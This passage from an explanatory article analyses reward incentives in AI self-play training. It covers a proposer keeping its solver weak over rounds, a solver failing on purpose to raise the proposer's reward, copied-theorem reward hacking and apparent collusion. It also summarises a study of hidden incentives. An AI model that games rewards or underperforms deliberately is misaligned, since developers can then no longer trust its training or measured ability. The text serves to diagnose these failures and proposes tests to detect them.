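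The researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording with the original theorem. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the solve-rate reward. It passed 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had only one run, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

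### What would pay over two rounds

These systems reward a proposer for its effect in the current round. A proposer that could gain from its influence on later rounds might propose different tasks.

Suppose it can set either a lesson or a drill in round 1. The solver gets 40% of the lesson's questions right and 50% of the drill's. In round 2, the proposer sets exam problems either way. The solver starts with an exam score of 0.2, which the lesson raises to 0.7 and the drill leaves unchanged. Practice on the exam problems in round 2 then raises the score to 0.8 after the lesson, or 0.5 after the drill. These invented numbers give the following rewards:

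| Round 1 task | Failure reward, 1 − s | Total | Progress on the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5, then 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Drill | 0.5, then 0.8 | 1.3 | 0, then 0.3 | 0.3 |

In round 1 alone, the lesson earns the proposer more under both rewards. Over two rounds, a proposer rewarded when the solver fails earns more with the drill, because it loses 0.1 in round 1 and gains 0.5 in round 2 from a solver that stayed weak. Alice has the same incentive to keep Bob slow.

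The progress reward still favours the lesson. On a fixed test, with no resets, the gains add up to the final score minus the starting score:

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) = P₂ − P₀

Delaying the solver's progress from one round to the next therefore doesn't increase the total reward. But this result depends on details that the published systems change.

In SOAR, the student returns to its starting point after each trial, so the teacher can be rewarded again for the same gain from the same questions. Optimising the teacher for total reward would favour slowing the student's progress. For example, a teacher that always produced gains of 0.009 would never reach the promotion threshold of 0.01, and would collect a total reward of 1.8 over 200 rounds. A teacher that produced gains of 0.05 for three rounds before each of four promotions, and then found nothing more to teach, would collect only 0.6, although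 its student would have learned far more.

CPMöbius multiplies the change in accuracy by s, so the rewards no longer add up to the overall improvement. If accuracy falls by 0.1 in a round where every question has s = 0.25, each question earns −0.025. If accuracy then recovers in a round where every question has s = 0.75, each earns 0.075. Over the two rounds, the coach gains 0.05 per question even though the player's accuracy is the same as at the start.

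CompassPlay's cosine doesn't limit the total either. It measures direction but not size, so a long series of tasks that each help slightly can earn more than a few that help a lot. The copied theorems show a related weakness within a single round, since they earned high rewards even though the solver had already proved them.

### Could a solver fail on purpose?

When the same network proposes and solves the tasks, as in *Absolute Zero*, it could learn to give wrong answers to increase its reward as proposer.

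Whether a solver could gain by failing on purpose depends on the reward formula. Suppose a system adds the proposer's reward to the solver's share of correct answers and trains the shared model on the sum. Under R-Zero's formula, a solver that always answers correctly gets a sum of 0 + 1 = 1. If it deliberately gets half its answers wrong, the sum rises to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Under the *Absolute Zero* rule, a solve rate of 7/8 gives 0.125 + 0.875 = 1, the same as always being right. *Absolute Zero* also penalizes the solver 0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format, so deliberate failure would lower the total.

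In practice, the training algorithm doesn't add the two rewards. Let π(x) be the probability that the proposer writes task x, and p(x) the probability that the solver completes it. If the proposer's reward is 1 − p(x), the full gradient of its average reward with respect to the shared parameters is:

average of [(1 − p(x)) × ∇log π(x)] − average of [∇p(x)]

The first part makes the proposer more likely to write tasks the solver fails, and the second would make the solver worse at those tasks. Standard training computes only the first part because it treats each proposal's measured solve rate as fixed.

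*Absolute Zero* rewards the solver's attempts separately and compares those rewards with a different baseline from the proposer's. A deliberate wrong answer scores below the solver's average, so training makes it less likely, however much the proposer gained from it. Because the two roles share parameters, updates to one can still change the other by accident, but nothing in a single round systematically reinforces changes that make the solver fail.

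The same reasoning applies to a proposer that keeps the solver weak. If training rewards each proposal only for the current round, the drill earns none of the extra 0.5 that comes in round 2. A designer could change this by training earlier proposals on the total reward across rounds.

Choosing among whole training runs could have the same effect without changing the reward. Suppose a developer runs 50 versions of the system and keeps the one whose proposer received the most reward. If the reward is 1 − s, this favours runs in which the solver stayed weak, whatever the reason. Choosing the run whose solver scores highest on a fixed test would avoid that pressure.

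### A test of hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such changes to training can make a learner act on an incentive it had ignored. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will receive later. For example, a news recommender can make its predictions more accurate by learning what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

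Their simplest test with rewards is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the learner to consider only its immediate reward, so it passed the test if it learned to defect. If it cooperated, it was giving up immediate reward to improve its later situation, as the proposer does when it sets the drill.

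Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners at once and, every few steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward.

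Selection can favour learners whose earlier moves put them in a better situation, which is part of the explanation. A control experiment replaced selection with an outer training loop that used the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which supports the idea that summing rewards across rounds can reveal the incentive.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so its current reward tends to be higher. Under a specially chosen starting condition, 10 of 30 learners trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated without any outer loop. Rewarding only the present therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation.

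The researchers tried *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and replacement after every step.

In a more complex simulation of a news recommender, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce those changes. The researchers think context swapping is unsuitable when the copies of the environment diverge, since each copy may then require different behaviour.

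For a self-play system, context swapping would mean rotating several proposers among several solvers. A proposer that kept one solver weak would pass the benefit to the next proposer. But solvers trained by different proposers would probably diverge too. Krueger and colleagues also didn't test a system in which one part sets tasks for another.

The evidence for long-range incentives in self-play is therefore indirect. The SOAR, CPMöbius and CompassPlay papers don't describe a proposer holding its solver back or a solver failing on purpose. But they mostly compare scores, costs and question quality, so these behaviours could go unnoticed. The closest observed case is the apparent collusion in PAIRED's robotics failure, which happened within single episodes rather than across rounds.

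Developers could look for deliberate failure by saving the proposer's questions and giving them to the same solver when the proposer's reward doesn't depend on the answers. If the solver can tell the two settings apart, a higher solve rate in the second would be a warning sign. To check whether a proposer was keeping its solver weak, developers could train two copies of a solver, one on that proposer's tasks and one on an untrained proposer's, and compare them on problems that neither proposer wrote.
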